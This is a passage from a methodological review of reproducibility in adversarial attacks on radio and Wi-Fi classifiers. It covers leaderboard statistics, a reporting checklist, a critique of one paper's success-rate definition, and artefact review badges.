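Test data similarly becomes less reliable as researchers reuse it. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe researchers who watch the test results during training and stop when they look good, and papers that leave out difficult test samples. New labelled radio signals are very easy to generate, unlike new labelled images, so a radio benchmark could draw a fresh test set from the same simulator for each evaluation. It could also keep one public set so that results stay comparable over the years. An entry that did much better on the public set than on the fresh one would probably have been tuned to it.

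New signals from the same simulator would still share its peculiarities. The networks that Snoap and colleagues trained on RadioML 2018.01A did little better than guessing on signals from another generator, so a leaderboard based on that dataset alone might rank networks by how well they fit it. Adding a second generator and some recordings from real radios would help, provided that the leaderboard shows the results for each source separately, because an average could hide a failure on one source behind a very good score on another.

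Leaderboards also tend to rank entries that the data can't separate. On an early CIFAR-10 list, the first two networks had robust accuracies of 66.58% and 65.88%. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a standard error of 0.47 percentage points. If the two errors were independent, the difference of 0.70 points would have a standard error of 0.67, and the order could easily be due to chance.

Both networks were tested on the same images, though, so McNemar's test might still detect a difference between them. Readers can run it only if the leaderboard publishes each network's result on each image.

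Comparing one trained network from each of two methods only compares two sets of weights. A leaderboard that ranks methods would need several training runs of each, and entries should share a rank when the difference between them is within the variation between training runs.

### A reporting checklist

Many wireless papers will be published without a benchmark, so the papers themselves have to contain what a second team needs to reproduce the work. Semmelrock and colleagues identify three common faults in descriptions of machine learning experiments: incomplete descriptions of the model or its training, undefined metrics, and selectively reported results. The list below is meant to prevent these faults in papers on radio attacks.

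| Item | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data | File, checksum, indices of each split, normalisation, SNR levels | Networks may otherwise face different signals, or see test signals during training |
| Training | Architecture, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, epochs, stopping rule, training SNR | Equal clean accuracy doesn't imply equal robustness |
| Attack | Goal, search method, steps, step size, restarts, loss, what the attacker knows | A poor search makes a network look robust |
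| Budget | PSR, PNR and SNR, where they apply, limit per input or on average | A single conversion error can exceed the reported effect |
| Channel | Model, coefficients, timing; for radio tests, recordings of each transmitter alone | The channel can remove most of a perturbation's effect |
| Metric and baselines | Inputs counted, definition of success, clean accuracy, random noise of equal power | The same attack can have several success rates |
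| Seeds | Separate seeds for training, data split and attack, with the number of runs for each | One seed can't show which step caused the variation |
| Uncertainty | Standard error or interval, and what varied | A ± without an explanation may describe a mixture of experiments |
| Failed runs | Every run started, with the rule for leaving any out | Reporting only the best run inflates the result |

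The last item can matter as much as a new defence. In the invented example of ten networks with a mean robust accuracy of 42% and a standard deviation of 9 points, a team that published only the best of the ten would report about 56% on average. Readers could not tell that the recipe usually does worse.

Data leakage deserves more attention than it usually gets in radio papers. Semmelrock and colleagues describe several forms, including duplicates shared between the training and test sets and input features chosen with the help of test data. For a radio classifier, leakage includes computing the mean and scale for normalisation from all windows before splitting them. The effect is probably small with 220,000 windows, but it could be noticeable with a few hundred.

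The first version of the Wi-Fi sensing evaluation is a good paper on which to try the checklist, because it reports much more than most:

| Item | First version of the Wi-Fi sensing evaluation | What a second team has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Three public datasets; standardised by subcarrier; fixed split | Which examples are in which split, as the listed sizes don't fit the stated shares |
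| Training | Adam, learning rate 0.001, weight decay, up to 100 epochs, early stopping after 25 epochs without improvement | Little for the large networks |
| Attack | PGD with 100 steps and five restarts; DeepFool with 100 iterations | Filter widths in the constrained attack |
| Budget | Three power ratios relative to the standardised input | The sign convention, and the ratio before standardising |
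| Channel | No transmission; a correlation model restricts the perturbation | Delay spread and smoothing width |
| Metric and baselines | Success rate, robust accuracy and F1 score | Which inputs the success rate counts, and the effect of random noise |
| Seeds | Five for each set-up | Which steps the seeds control, apart from the fixed split |
| Uncertainty | Standard deviations over mixed settings | Variation between seeds for one network, attack and budget |
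| Failed runs | None mentioned | Whether any occurred |

A reader can partly reconstruct one of the missing entries, which is the set of inputs that the success rate covers. The formula counts every input that the network gets wrong under attack, including those it already got wrong. But according to the text, success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% on inputs that the network originally classified correctly. After adversarial training, the small networks have a clean F1 score of 75.4% on UT-HAR, a success rate of 26.1% and an F1 score under attack of 59.5%. (Averaged over several classes, the F1 score is often close to accuracy.) If the rate covers all inputs, the networks should classify about 74% of them correctly under attack. If it covers only those that were originally correct, they should classify 0.754 × 0.739, or about 56%, correctly. The reported 59.5% is much closer to 56%,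 so the program probably left out the inputs that were already wrong.

### What artefact reviewers check

Outside reviewers can check some of these items before or after publication. The ACM has separate badges for artefacts that are in a permanent public archive, artefacts that reviewers have examined, and main results that somebody other than the authors has obtained again. An availability badge therefore doesn't mean that anyone has run the code. ACM WiSec, a conference on wireless and mobile security, has a reproducibility label for papers.

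In 2019, the machine learning conference NeurIPS introduced a checklist for authors to fill in when they submit a paper, and a challenge in which independent teams tried to reproduce accepted papers. According to Hicsonmez and colleagues, the challenge covered 173 of 1,427 accepted papers, or 12%. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* combines checklists with badges and has a separate track for reports that reproduce its own papers. Writing these reports gives reviewers a publication, unlike serving on a badge committee.

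EuroSys, a conference on computer systems, has looked at its past artefact reviews and proposes letting authors submit artefacts at different stages of the review process. If artefacts are checked before acceptance, reviewers can still reject the paper or ask for a correction. After acceptance, a paper that fails the check usually just doesn't get a badge, and readers can't distinguish it from a paper whose authors never applied for one.

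To make that difference visible, Hicsonmez and colleagues propose giving every paper a status for its training and test logs, its recomputed metrics and its software. The logs, for example, would be marked as consistent with the paper, inconclusive, inconsistent or unavailable. For an attack on a modulation classifier, these checks would catch an accuracy calculated over the wrong SNR levels or a figure copied from an abandoned run.

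They acknowledge that consistent logs do not rule out data leakage or a manipulated dataset. The proposal also wouldn't show whether an attack was thorough. For example, a log may correctly record that PGD ran for 20 steps with a step size ten times the bound, and the recomputed accuracy would match the reported one exactly. The reviewer would have to know that this setting makes the attack weak.

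Full artefact review has the same limit if reviewers only rerun the supplied script, because they reproduce its mistakes. Hicsonmez and colleagues warn that code often differs from the method in the paper, so a successful run may confirm a different method from the one the paper describes. A reviewer with an hour to spare could run more useful checks, such as recomputing the perturbation's power from the saved arrays, replacing the perturbation with random noise, or doubling the number of attack steps.

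Over-the-air results are harder to review because reviewers rarely have the same radios and cannot recreate the exact conditions in the room. They can still check the analysis of the recordings, including the power ratios and the network's decisions. A badge awarded on that basis would certify only that the recordings support the published numbers, so a paper that displays it should state whether anyone has tested the attack from another position, against a retrained network or on a different receiver.
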